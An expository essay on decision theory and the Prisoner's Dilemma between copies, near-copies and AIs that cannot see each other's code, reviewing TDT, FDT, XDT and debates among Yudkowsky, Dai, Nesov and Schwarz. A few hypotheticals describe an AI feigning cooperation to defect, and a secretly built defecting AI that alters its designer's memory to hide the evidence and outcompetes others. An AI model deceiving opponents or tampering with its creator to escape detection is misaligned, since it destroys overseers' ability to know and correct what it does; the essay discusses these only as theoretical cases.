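A more vivid version of the case makes it easier to judge whether "setting" the output of a computation is a real power or a figure of speech. A program and its exact copy are light-years apart in identical simulated rooms. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Each room also contains a whiteboard. To make certain words appear on its copy's board, the program only has to write them on its own board. It could not make the two boards differ, even if it were offered ten million dollars to do so.

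Supporters of cooperation conclude that the program controls its twin's move, in the sense of "control" that matters for choosing, though they don't claim that it changes anything. If both programs start running on Monday and choose on Friday, their code and starting state already determine both moves on Monday. Most people who believe that deterministic agents can make choices would still say that the program controls its own move. If it can control that move even though its code had already determined it, it can also control its twin's move, which the same code determined.

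A causal theorist can answer that the matching boards show only that the programs have the same origin. We test whether one thing controls another by interfering with the first and watching the second. If an outside force moved the program's arm to write something different, the twin's board would not change. Yudkowsky has an imaginary causal theorist make this reply about Newcomb's problem, arguing that if a force unknown to the predictor pressed the one-box button for a player the predictor expected to take both boxes, the player would get nothing. Control also normally runs in one direction, but here each program would have to control the other.

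The test with the outside force is a fair test of the physical movement but not of the decision, because the program has not decided anything if something else moves its arm. The program needs to predict what will happen if its own reasoning reaches a particular conclusion, and in that case its twin's reasoning will reach the same one.

Yudkowsky also accuses causal decision theorists of inconsistency. He imagines one, Bob, who watches a thousand people play Newcomb's problem. Each time someone takes only the opaque box, Bob correctly infers that it contains the million. When his own turn comes, he treats his choice as unconnected with the contents of the box, so he uses one causal diagram for everyone else and another for himself, although the game is the same. Bob could reply that predicting and deciding are different tasks, and that someone who is still deciding has no use for evidence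 about what she will decide. Yudkowsky concedes that no experiment can settle the matter, because CDT, EDT and TDT can all correctly predict the result of the act an agent performs, and they disagree about the results of acts she does not perform.

### How much correlation is enough

Few pairs of players are exact copies, so it is useful to know how strong the correlation has to be. Let p be the probability that Column cooperates if Row cooperates, and q the probability that Column cooperates if Row defects. With the standard payoffs, Row's expected payoffs are:

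- Cooperate: 5p + 0(1 − p) = 5p
- Defect: 6q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 5q

Cooperating is better when 5p exceeds 1 + 5q, so p − q must exceed 1/5, the same 20 percentage points that appeared in Spohn's equilibrium. Row should defect if Column cooperates 95 percent of the time when she cooperates and 80 percent of the time when she defects. She should cooperate if the figures are 30 and 5 percent, even though Column will probably defect either way.

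The threshold is 1/5 because a player who cooperates gives up 1 and adds 5 to the other's payoff. If Row cooperates, she loses 1 for certain, but her chance of receiving 5 is higher by p − q. In any Prisoner's Dilemma with this structure, the threshold is the amount a cooperator gives up divided by the amount the other player gains. For the twins with the whiteboards, it is a thousand dollars divided by a million, or 1/1000. Cooperating must appeal in their case partly because of these stakes, since even a faint correlation would justify it.

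Another version sets a much higher threshold. Two civilizations that have never met, and never will again, catch sight of each other through a wormhole, and each picks one person to play. A player who cooperates dies with a probability of 1 percent. A player who defects makes the other die with a probability of 2 percent. Cooperating costs half as much as it gives, so a selfish player should cooperate only if p − q exceeds 1/2. Concern for the other player lowers the bar. If Row values the other's life at a fraction K of her own, she should cooperate when K and p − q together come to more than about one half. A third of the required amount might come from kindness, for instance, and the rest from correlation. (Correlation can also arise because each player predicts the other, which is a separate mechanism.)

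The three decision theories can all use the inequality, but they calculate p and q differently. EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities. CDT holds Column's move fixed, so p − q is always zero. TDT uses the probabilities that result from setting the output of Row's computation, which are 1 and 0 for an exact copy.

### Correlation between ordinary people

If you knew nothing else about human behaviour, you could learn a fair amount about one person's choice in a dilemma from the choice of another person facing the same one. But people do know other things, and a simple model shows how quickly such knowledge weakens the correlation. Suppose Row thinks of herself and Column as two members of a large group, and at first regards every share of cooperators, from none to all, as equally likely. Her own move is then her only evidence about that share. If she cooperates, her probability that Column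 cooperates is 2/3, and if she defects it is 1/3. The difference of 1/3 is well above 1/5, so EDT recommends cooperating.

Now suppose that she has already watched n other members of the group play. Whatever they did, the difference between p and q shrinks to 1/(n + 3):

| Players Row has already watched | p − q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 |
| 100 | 1/103 |

After three observations, Row no longer has enough reason to cooperate. Her own move is still evidence about Column's, but it is only one case among several. The model is crude because it assumes she resembles Column no more than she resembles anyone else. If she knew Column was her exact copy, watching a hundred strangers would make no difference, and p − q would still be 1.

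Oesterheld makes the same point with a story about a postal worker. Twenty people play a game by post, and each can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or keep $5 for herself. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. Cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the chance that each of the other nineteen cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. A player who hears only that all twenty think alike may well believe that it does. But when she goes to mail her choice, the postal worker tells her that he can now predict these games almost perfectly, and that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. She now learns almost nothing new about their choices from her own, so she defects. She would defect for the same reason if he had told her that all of them would cooperate.

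Everyone else in the story had a similar conversation at the post office, and nearly all of them defected for the same reason. Each player gained by using the information, but they would all have been better off if nobody had received it. Oesterheld's phrase for this is "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

He extends the argument from correlation to near-copies. Two players who differ in a childhood memory or in their skill at basketball, or who read the rules in different typefaces, would still almost certainly make the same choice, because these differences don't affect their reasoning. But he does not think real people are often so alike. Even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he would not treat his own choice as nearly determining everyone else's, and he says the conditions for superrationality usually don't hold on Earth. He therefore applies the idea mainly to agents in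 distant parts of the universe, about whom we have no other evidence.

### When two programs carry out the same computation

TDT requires more than a rough resemblance between computations, because its graph needs a definite node for Row's computation and definite arrows leading out of it. But identical source code is too strict a test, because different methods can be guaranteed to give the same result. In a story that Yudkowsky retells, the young Gauss had to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and saw immediately that the answer was 5,050. He was bound to get the same result as if he had performed the ninety-nine additions his teacher had in mind. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that two computations can share a node if, whenever either one has a certain output, the other must have it too.

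The inputs do not have to be identical either. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, whose output varies with its input, while 678 × 987 is a computation, which has only one output. By this definition, a program in a room with green walls and its copy in a room with blue walls carry out different computations. But if the colour of the walls is irrelevant to their decision, one would still expect them to decide alike. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who runs a million simulations of a player called Andy in rooms of every colour except green, finds that 999 in every thousand take one box, and confidently predicts what Andy will do in a green room.

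Here the connection is only probable, and Yudkowsky has no settled way to represent it. He suggests drawing an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, because a change in Andy would alter the prediction, while an error in the prediction would not alter Andy. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool for uncertainty about how mathematical statements are related. His suggestion is even harder to apply to two programs that are only similar, because neither is a prediction of the other and so nothing determines which way the arrow should run.

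Two programs can also give equal outputs by coincidence. Suppose Column's program consists of a single instruction to cooperate. If Row's program cooperates too, anyone who knows both outputs can prove that they are equal. But Row's program should defect against this opponent and collect 6. The two programs share a node only if Column's would have output "defect" had Row's done so, which is a claim about a computation having an output that it does not have.

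Two decisions can also be negatively correlated. Suppose Column's program works out what S returns and does the opposite. The two outputs are as closely linked as those of exact copies, but p is now 0 and q is 1. Row's program gets nothing by cooperating and 6 by defecting, so TDT recommends defecting. A strong logical correlation is therefore a reason to cooperate only if the other player is more likely to cooperate when one cooperates oneself.

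*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists most of these gaps. It mentions computations that depend on other computations, are "uncertainly correlated" with them, or reason about them without simulating them exactly. Yudkowsky argued that TDT was still an improvement on CDT, whose supporters take the probabilities of their counterfactuals as given.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz, who described the student deciding whether to study, does not think these gaps are minor. He refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An agent who follows FDT considers what would happen if FDT, treated as a mathematical function, returned one act or another for her problem. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a clone, she supposes the function returns "stay silent", notes that the clone would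 then stay silent too, and stays silent herself.

Schwarz's main technical objection is that all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false, and nobody has a good model of what would be the case if a mathematical falsehood were true. Mathematicians make such suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the function in fact returns "cooperate", supposing that it returns "defect" lets one derive that Row gets 1, but also that she gets 6 or a million. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to this problem may assume that its answers to all other problems stay the same. If not, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

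Yudkowsky's account of the calculators is a partial reply. Someone who does not know whether 678 × 987 is 669,186 or 669,168 can sensibly consider both possibilities, although one of them is contradictory. But she only has to work out what she could infer about the two displays from each answer. An agent using TDT or FDT must also decide which other facts, including mathematical ones, change with the output it supposes. The answer seems clear for exact copies. The theory does not provide an answer for other cases, and Schwarz reports that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call this the main open question.

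He wonders why the agent should suppose a falsehood at all. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this situation, which might be false but is not impossible. This would avoid the contradictions, but she would still have to say whether Column is the same kind of agent, which raises the same difficulty as saying when two programs are the same.

Schwarz also disputes that agents who follow FDT do better. In an example he calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father once faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a man who follows CDT.

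A defender of FDT can answer that the man who follows CDT exists only because his father did not follow it. Like a lone defector, he benefits from someone else's cooperation. A son who really carried out the same computation as his father could not benefit in this way. But this answer requires the man to accept a miserable life for the sake of an event that has already happened, and many people will share Schwarz's view that this cannot be good advice.

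Schwarz suggests a different solution for the clones. If each cared about the other's sentence as much as her own, the dilemma would disappear, as it does for any player who gives enough weight to the other's payoff. He argues that someone who wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours could give it CDT and some concern for others. This may be a good way to design agents, but it does not help copies who care only about their own payoffs, and Schwarz still advises them to confess.

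### Why near-identical twins might still defect

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* accepts that twins should cooperate, but argues that theories like TDT and FDT recommend this only when the twins are exactly alike. No real agent could follow such a theory perfectly, because the calculations would be too long. It would have to take shortcuts, such as estimating expected utilities from a random sample of possibilities, and two agents would probably take different shortcuts. Their decision procedures would then be two distinct mathematical functions, each with its own node in the causal graph.

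Suppose that the ideal theory gives an answer that neither agent knows for certain, and that each agent's approximation matches it with probability a, independently of the other's. Before calculating, Row thinks the ideal answer is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect". Learning that her own approximation returns "cooperate" gives her evidence about the ideal answer, and so about Column's move. The difference p − q is (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 when the approximations are right 90 percent of the time and exceeds 1/5 when they are right more than about 72 percent of the time. Above that threshold, an agent who conditions on her own output, as in EDT, will cooperate.

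An agent who intervenes on her own output, as in TDT, will defect. No arrow runs from her approximation to Column's, so setting the output of hers does not change Column's. For her, p − q is therefore zero, and defecting is better by exactly 1, as under CDT. She has no influence over her twin because they use different short cuts, even though that difference might never have affected either decision.

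One reply is that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. With the standard payoffs, Row would need to give this a probability of more than 1/5, which is hard to justify when there are so many ways to approximate a theory. A better reply is that approximation may not be necessary in a problem as simple as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents can work out the ideal answer exactly. The essay responds that both agents would still have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place, because it treats a node as a complete table of answers to every problem in some set. But that is a choice about how to draw the graph. On Yudkowsky's test, two programs can share a node for this one decision even if they disagree about many others. This weakens the objection for programs that provably agree about the dilemma, but not for programs that only probably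 agree.

The agents might also reason that since both are trying to follow the ideal theory, each should act as though she were setting the ideal theory's answer. Row would then have some influence over Column's approximation, which depends on that answer. The essay doubts that this reasoning is legitimate. Row's program does not compute the ideal answer, and if its output has no real effect on that answer, she is only pretending to have influence and has no reason not to defect.

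The essay concludes that agents should use conditional probabilities, even in a theory that is otherwise like FDT, but it does not claim that such agents will always cooperate. If their developers gave them different starting principles, the correlation between their decisions could be too weak. An agent with too little computing power might also fail to notice a correlation that exists.

Using conditional probabilities also brings back the problem of the gum and the gene, which was Yudkowsky's reason for intervening on the computation. Defenders of EDT usually answer it with the tickle defence. Someone with the gene will notice that she feels like chewing gum, and once she has taken this into account, chewing it gives her no further evidence about her genes. But Yudkowsky notes that, according to the defence's own supporters, it also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It could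 also undermine cooperation between near-identical twins. If Row already knows which way she is inclined, and takes this as evidence of how Column is inclined, her final choice may give her too little further evidence about Column's move to make cooperating worthwhile.

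## Two AIs that cannot see each other's source code

Exact copies can know that they are copies, but two AIs built by different people, or on different planets, may have to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with no way to check how the other decides. Dai, Yudkowsky, Nesov and others argued about this case in August 2009, in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai proposed in the post, much as Yudkowsky did, that an AI should choose the output of its computation. He doubted that this would lead two such AIs to cooperate, for reasons that appear in some of his earlier writing.

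### Dai's earlier doubts

One of those texts, "Smart Losers", describes a game in which clever players end up worse off. Many players repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 10. Half of the results, apparently chosen at random, become public, and the rest stay secret. Players cooperate with anyone in good standing, and a player who publicly defects against someone in good standing loses her own good standing.

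Suppose that each round matters 70 percent as much as the one before, and that half of all results become public. An ordinary player who defects against another gains 1 now, but if the result becomes public, she loses 2 in every later round. Her expected loss is about 2.3, so she does better to cooperate. Now suppose that a few clever players can predict which results will stay secret, and that everyone knows who they are. They defect whenever nobody will find out. An ordinary player who defects against one of them avoids a loss of 10 in the secret rounds and gains 1 in the public ones. She is better off by 5.5 on average, which is more than she can expect to lose. Ordinary players therefore defect against clever players, who defect in return and miss most of the gains from cooperation.

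Yudkowsky told Dai in 2009 to retract the text because "Smart agents win." He argued that clever players would foresee how others would react and would therefore cooperate even in secret. Dai replied that ordinary players cannot simulate clever ones and instead learn from experience how clever players behave, so their expectations do not depend on what any one clever player decides. He added that a mutant who defected in secret would do better than clever players who did not. Yudkowsky granted that clever players can lose when others have mistaken beliefs about them, but did not think evolutionary stability had any bearing on how an agent should choose. However, Dai's claim was about how intelligence evolved, and this objection does not refute it.

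The clever players would keep their good standing if they could prove that they cooperate in secret. On 14 July 2008, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai started a thread called "prove your source code" on the mailing list SL4. He asked how superintelligent machines could prove their source code to each other. Tim Freeman suggested a procedure, quoted by Dai (2009), in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, by which machine A can convince machine B that it runs source code S:

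1. A agrees to let a new machine, A′, replace it.
2. A and B jointly monitor the construction of A′, and both see that it runs S.
3. A gives A′ all its resources and shuts down.

B watched the construction of the machine it will deal with, so it does not have to trust A's claims about its own code. B does have to be sure that A has kept nothing back, such as a second machine somewhere else. The procedure also takes a lot of resources. With the standard payoffs, each player gets 5 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, so replacing the machines makes sense only if it reduces each player's payoff by less than 4.

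Two days after Dai started that thread, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compared AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, which arise when the people running a company pursue interests other than its owners'. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could do it by jointly creating a third AI. If both handed everything over to this successor, no separate player would be left to defect. A successor that cared equally about both sets of goals would pick the outcome with the highest total payoff, which gives each side 5.

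By April 2009 Yudkowsky had persuaded Dai to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but not to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Lewis had argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two are "one and the same problem", and if he was right, Dai's different choices need explaining. Dai pointed to a difference in what the players can find out. Yudkowsky had discussed a game against a "paperclipper", an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. He would cooperate if he expected the paperclipper to cooperate if and only if he did, and would otherwise defect. The paperclipper would want to convince him that it met this condition and then defect.

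Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor sees through any deception, but game theorists usually assume that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot convince each other that their moves will match, or that doing so would take a prohibitive amount of resources. Dai suspected that this was false for some agents when enough was at stake. But if checking takes more resources than cooperation would bring, they cannot cooperate. Lewis's comparison of the payoffs still holds, but it doesn't help a player find out whether her opponent's move depends on hers.

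A commenter called saturn suggested relying on an opponent's track record. Suppose 87 percent of the opponent's earlier one-shot games ended in mutual defection, 12 percent in mutual cooperation and 1 percent in a mixed result. The opponent then cooperated with at least 92 percent of the players who cooperated with him and at most about 1 percent of those who defected. Taken at face value, these figures put p − q above 0.9, where 0.2 would be enough. Dai replied that he could not tell why the opponent had cooperated. The opponent might really cooperate with players whose moves match his own, or he might only want people to think so, and the difference would show up only in a game whose result stayed secret.

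Dai returned to the subject on 31 July in *An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation*, and two weeks later he posted his new decision theory.

### The design game

The dispute in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory* began with a puzzle. Omega, the usual name on LessWrong for a being that predicts choices, asks Alice and Bob to each design an AI. Both designers are at least as skilled as Yudkowsky and Nesov. The AIs first face some problems on their own, including Newcomb's, and then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Each designer's payoff is their AI's total score.

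Dai thought people could rationally defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that the designers are the real players and the AIs only carry out their strategies, so Alice, one of the designers, should build an AI that defects. But if both AIs follow TDT and know it, hers seems likely to cooperate. She would have to write an exception into its code to make it defect, and Dai thought a sound theory should not need exceptions.

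Dai saw only two ways for an AI that follows TDT to defect without one. It could believe that its opponent does not follow TDT, but if Bob's AI does follow it, Alice would have to give hers a false belief. Or it could believe that the two decisions are logically independent even though both AIs follow TDT, but he did not see how they could be. If neither way worked, TDT could not be the final answer.

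Yudkowsky asked why anyone would want the AIs to defect. Dai said that he did not want them to, any more than he wanted two human players to defect, but that the rules made it inevitable. Alice's and Bob's minds were not logically related, so each would gain by defecting whatever the other did.

Yudkowsky argued that no exception was necessary, because under TDT an agent cooperates with another TDT agent only if setting its own output to "cooperate" makes the other's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. If designers often slip exceptions into their AIs, an AI that follows TDT will take this into account and defect. Dai challenged him to describe how such an AI would play against a paperclipper built by a long-lost alien race, then withdrew the challenge because he had found the answer himself. The AI would estimate what fraction of AI builders in the universe follow TDT,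 find that it was probably low, and defect.

Yudkowsky also objected to the claim that the designers' choices are independent. Dai was using a single argument to predict that all designers would defect. Such a prediction requires some idea of how designers think, and Yudkowsky said that this already amounts to guessing their source code. He imagined watching trades between civilizations that had never met. If the first three ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the same of the fourth. If they ended in mutual defection, Yudkowsky would admit that he had been wrong. Either way, both would be expecting separate species to reason alike, just as they would expect those species to find the same factors of 123,456.

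He is right that Dai's prediction assumes a common pattern, but Alice also needs to know whether Bob would have chosen differently if she had. If designers defect because they evolved a stubborn inclination to, Alice can predict Bob's choice, but he would have made the same choice whatever she did. If they defect because they have all worked through the argument that she is working through now, and would give it up if they found a mistake in it, then Bob would have reached a different conclusion if she had. Dai's ability to predict the designers is compatible with both explanations.

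The trades between civilizations do not distinguish them either. In the simple model of an unknown share of cooperators, a player who has watched three trades has seen six players choose, so p − q has fallen to 1/9 and she should defect. If all the players were running the same computation as her, p − q would still be 1, but she could see three identical results in either case.

When a participant called it perfectly conceivable that two human designers would cooperate, Dai also conceded that it was possible, though he still thought it unlikely.

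### Whether a defector would adopt TDT

Yudkowsky hoped that agents with many different starting points would end up adopting TDT. Dai argued that an agent that always defects would never adopt it unless it could prove to other agents that it had. Without proof, they have to treat it the same whether or not it has switched. Switching might also make it cooperate in games where it would otherwise have defected, and each time it did, its payoff would be 1 lower for any given move by the other player.

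Yudkowsky objected that holding the other player's move fixed assumes the answer, like holding the contents of the boxes fixed in Newcomb's problem. Dai replied that the agent has not adopted TDT yet and can only judge the change by the theory it already has. Dai was right about this, and Yudkowsky said he had never claimed otherwise about pure CDT agents. If such an agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m., it will take one box whenever the predictor examines its code after 7, because its new code then causes the prediction, but it will still take both boxes if the predictor saw its code at 6:59. Yudkowsky thought people would find this distinction senseless because they are not pure CDT agents, and most feel at least some pull towards taking one box if the stakes are high enough.

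Dai thought that if an agent that always defects expected to face Newcomb's problem, it would switch to a theory that handles that problem better but still defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He also sketched a theory of this kind that needed no exceptions.

### Doing what the creator would have wanted

A designer adds an exception when her AI would otherwise do something she does not want, so an AI that always did what its designer would have wanted would never need one. Dai called this idea "exceptionless decision theory", or XDT. When the AI receives an input X, it supposes that its designer had unlimited time and computing power when she wrote the code, and so could have written a lookup table with the best output for every possible input. The AI works out which table she would have chosen, given her beliefs and her own decision theory at the time, and returns the entry for X.

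Suppose that the creator follows CDT:

- **Newcomb's problem.** The predictor will examine the AI after she has built it, so the entry she writes affects the prediction. "One box" leads to $1,000,000 and "both boxes" to $1,000. She writes "one box".
- **The Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden code.** The other AI cannot see the table, so her entry has no effect on its move. Whatever that move is, defecting brings 1 more. She writes "defect".

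An AI built on XDT therefore does what Dai thought Alice would want in both problems, without an exception. He conjectured that if its creator followed TDT, it would behave exactly like an AI built on TDT. He also thought XDT was reflectively consistent, meaning an AI using it would have no reason to switch to another theory. Yudkowsky had said that an AI running CDT would lose in problems like Newcomb's. Dai answered that such an AI, if it could rewrite itself, would immediately replace CDT with XDT or something equivalent.

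One participant jokingly called XDT "pass the buck" decision theory. This is a real objection, because XDT reproduces whatever theory the creator already has. Alice's AI defects if she follows CDT and cooperates in suitable cases if she follows TDT, so she cannot use XDT to choose between them. Another participant pointed out that human creators run on brains rather than decision theories. Dai suggested approximating a person by a selection of theories, beliefs and preferences. He added that he was only exploring what followed from the idea, not claiming that XDT was a good design for an AI.

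XDT also has the problem with dates. If the predictor made its prediction before the creator wrote the table, a creator who follows CDT thinks she can no longer influence it. So she writes "both boxes", even if the predictor knew her well enough to foresee this. Dai accepted the corresponding result for another predictor problem.

Dai's best argument for XDT was that an AI using it cannot do worse than one using TDT in the same world, provided that nobody can tell them apart before the game. Opponents would then treat both alike, so the AI using XDT would get 1 more by defecting whenever the one using TDT would have cooperated. But Dai added that a world full of XDT does worse than a world full of TDT. With the standard payoffs, everyone gets 1 in the XDT world and can get 5 in the TDT world. To choose between the theories, Alice has to know whether she is placing one AI in a fixed world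 or making a choice that many other designers make along with her. The case of Alice and Bob had left that open.

### The designer with a brain lesion

One participant thought it was the same choice and gave a version of Hofstadter's argument, which is that two designers who are both good at finding whatever wins will find the same move, and so will cooperate.

Dai tried to reduce the argument to absurdity by imagining one designer with a brain lesion that makes him unconsciously defect but leaves his skill at building AIs intact. If he built an AI that defected while everyone else built cooperators, he would take everybody else's "lunch money", and his AI could take over the world.

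The participant replied that this man just got lucky. Nobody can copy his success by deliberately giving herself a lesion, because that would be a decision to defect, and others who reason as she does would make it too. Nor should the other designers change their plans because of him. Suppose there are 1,000 designers and each AI plays one random opponent. If the other 999 designers build cooperators, each expects about 4.995, and he gets 6. If they all switch to defectors to stop him from exploiting them, they get 1 each. Yudkowsky added that the lesion has to be rare and unpredictable. If many designers had one, AIs that follow TDT would expect defection and defect themselves.

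This is a good answer. The man with the lesion gains because his defection does not come from the reasoning he shares with the others, so someone who is still reasoning cannot use his case as a guide. Dai accepted that his argument "wasn't quite sufficient" and later in the discussion offered another case, which he thought was likely to happen.

In the new case, Yudkowsky has the correct intuition and convinces everyone except Dai, who is "too stupid to realize" that his own is wrong. Dai pretends to agree, but secretly builds an AI that is like a TDT agent except that it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The AI then removes the last evidence by altering his brain so that he believes he built an ordinary TDT agent, and it beats all the others. Dai asked why he should change his mind instead of winning.

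This man reasons his way to defection, so the reply about luck does not cover him. Yudkowsky's other reply to the lesion case does. He argued that if building an AI that defects really is the smart thing to do, AIs that are good at predicting others will expect their opponents to defect. This argument holds if many designers think like Dai. If he is the only one, the other AIs are right to expect cooperation from almost everyone, and he scores 6 against each of them.

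### How many opponents have to reason alike

Dai conceded that the lesion case was not enough. Before describing the secret defector, he made a longer argument about whole populations. He claimed that TDT could not have evolved, and that until a few years earlier almost everyone had followed some decision theory under which they would defect in the one-shot game. Some people might switch to TDT when they heard of it, he argued. If enough members of an identifiable group switched, and everyone knew how many, those who had switched should cooperate with any member of the group, even though they could not tell who else had switched.

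With the standard payoffs, "enough" is easy to work out. Suppose that a fraction f of a player's possible opponents mirror her, so that they make whichever move she makes, and that the rest defect regardless:

- Cooperate: 5f + 0(1 − f) = 5f
- Defect: 1f + 1(1 − f) = 1

Cooperating is better when 5f exceeds 1, so more than a fifth of the opponents have to mirror her. This is the earlier condition on p − q, with p equal to f and q equal to 0. The threshold would be the same if the other opponents always cooperated or tossed coins, because their moves would add the same amount to her expected payoff whether she cooperates or defects. Unconditional cooperators therefore give her no extra reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky remarked that an AI that cooperated with strangers out of a human sense of honour would only lead a TDT agent to defect against it.

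The last column below shows what a player who always defects would get in the same population if the players who mirror each other choose whichever move is better for them.

| Share who mirror each other | They cooperate | They defect | Constant defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

Above the threshold, the constant defector always gets 1 more than the cooperators. The cooperators are still right to cooperate, because they would each get 1 if they all defected. Dai's observation that defectors win and Yudkowsky's advice to cooperate are therefore both correct for the same table.

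Dai thought the threshold would often be much higher, because defectors can do more damage in some games than in others. Suppose a lone cooperator loses L instead of getting nothing, and the other payoffs stay the same. Cooperating is then better only if f exceeds (1 + L)/(5 + L). This threshold is about 73 percent if L is 10, as in "Smart Losers", and about 96 percent if L is 100.

Defectors may also use their gains to multiply. If each type grew in proportion to its payoff, a population with 90 percent cooperators would have 88 percent after one generation, and the share would keep falling. Dai argued that in such cases the threshold must be close to 100 percent, because even a single defector could start a chain reaction that ended with defectors holding all the resources.

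He doubted that nearly all skilled AI designers would adopt TDT, and saw no evolutionary reason why human minds should be flexible enough to do so. With the standard payoffs, however, a little over a fifth of them adopting it would be enough to justify cooperation. Yudkowsky thought that the AIs themselves should calculate the proportion. By this stage the two agreed that an AI following TDT should cooperate in some populations and defect in others, and they disagreed mainly about which kind of population it was likely to meet.

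### What players who follow TDT need to know

Nesov rejected the calculation's assumption that all players who follow TDT make the same move. A player's move depends on what she knows as well as on her decision theory. Two players who know that they both follow TDT might still defect, depending on exactly what they know about each other and how they know it. In his view, giving up CDT makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

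Dai agreed that players need common knowledge of the relevant probabilities and payoffs. Suppose 30 percent of a group follow TDT, which would be enough for cooperation if this were common knowledge, but half of these wrongly believe the share is only 10 percent. That half will defect. The rest, if they know about the mistake, can count on only 15 percent of the group to choose as they do, so they should defect as well. Everyone in the group then gets a payoff of 1.

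Nesov also questioned whether mutual cooperation is the only sensible agreement between two such players. If Column always cooperates and Row defects with probability d, Row expects 5 + d and Column expects 5 − 5d. No other arrangement is better for both, so these outcomes are as efficient as mutual cooperation, and Column still gets more than 1 as long as d is below 0.8. Row wants d to be as high as possible, so the players face a bargaining problem, which Nesov said he did not know how to solve.

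The objection does not apply to exact copies with identical inputs, since neither could get a better bargain than the other. It matters more when the players differ. One participant asked what two identical implementations of TDT would do in an asymmetrical game, with payoffs in human lives for one player and in paperclips for the other. Symmetry does not determine a unique outcome in that game. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not yet handle some decision problems and that his claims for TDT did not extend to them.

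### Designers with different intuitions

Dai tried once more to work out what Alice should build. He imagined a universe where no AI can prove its source code and several kinds of species build AIs. Members of some species find Yudkowsky's view obvious and build AIs that follow TDT. In other species, everyone finds Dai's view obvious, and they build AIs that follow XDT and always defect. In species like ours, people disagree, and some have no strong intuition or prefer to settle the question by a formal method. Dai counted LessWrong readers among these undecided designers.

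He argued that if there are few undecided designers in the universe, they should build defectors. Other AIs cannot tell who built an opponent, so this small group's choice will hardly change how often they cooperate. Suppose committed TDT builders made 50 percent of all opponents and undecided designers made another 10 percent. If the undecided designers choose TDT, 60 percent of all AIs cooperate, and the designers' AIs each have an expected payoff of 3. If they choose XDT, the committed builders' AIs still have reason to cooperate with everyone, and the undecided designers' defecting AIs each have an expected payoff of 3.5.

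Dai's conclusion does not hold for every small group. Suppose only 15 percent are committed to TDT, and the undecided again make up 10 percent. If the undecided choose TDT, the TDT share is 25 percent, which is above the threshold, so all these AIs cooperate and expect 1.25 each. If the undecided choose XDT and the other AIs predict this, the remaining 15 percent defect as well, and everyone gets 1. The undecided designers therefore do better with TDT, because their choice determines whether the TDT share passes the threshold.

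The 60 percent case is a problem for Yudkowsky's assurance that Alice never needs an exception. If she is one of the undecided and her AI follows TDT, its move is correlated with the moves of 60 percent of its opponents, so it cooperates. Her own choice of design is correlated with only 10 percent of them, so she would rather it defected, even though she and the AI have each calculated correctly from their own positions.

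Dai was puzzled that the designers who decide to build defectors would win, and asked how that could be the wrong decision. He wondered whether anyone could understand such problems without a formal theory of logical correlation. He also conceded that his calculation might understate the correlation between designers, because intuitions come from unconscious reasoning that may resemble explicit reasoning. In that case, some of the committed builders might have reached a different view if the undecided designers had done so. With the numbers above, the undecided would do better by choosing TDT only if this were true of the builders of more than another 10 percent of all AIs.

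## How a defector can profit from correlated cooperators

Alice could not decide which AI to build because she didn't know how many other designers would choose as she did. On 19 August 2009, in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai described a game with only one designer, which removes this uncertainty. He presented it as a simple case in which TDT loses and CDT wins. He also thought it proved that TDT is not reflectively consistent, since an agent using TDT would want to switch to another theory.

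### The submission game

Omega hosts a game for three AI players, building two and letting you design the third. Omega's AIs both run TDT and cannot modify their own code, but one wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples. Omega first shows them your AI's source code, which Dai considered fair because you know how Omega's AIs work. It then picks two of the three players at random for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, without telling either whom it is facing.

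If you submit an AI that follows CDT, it will defect, and Omega's AIs can see this in its code. When Omega picks one of its own AIs, the opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT player, which makes the same move, or your AI, which defects. The TDT player's expected payoffs are:

- Cooperate: ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5
- Defect: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

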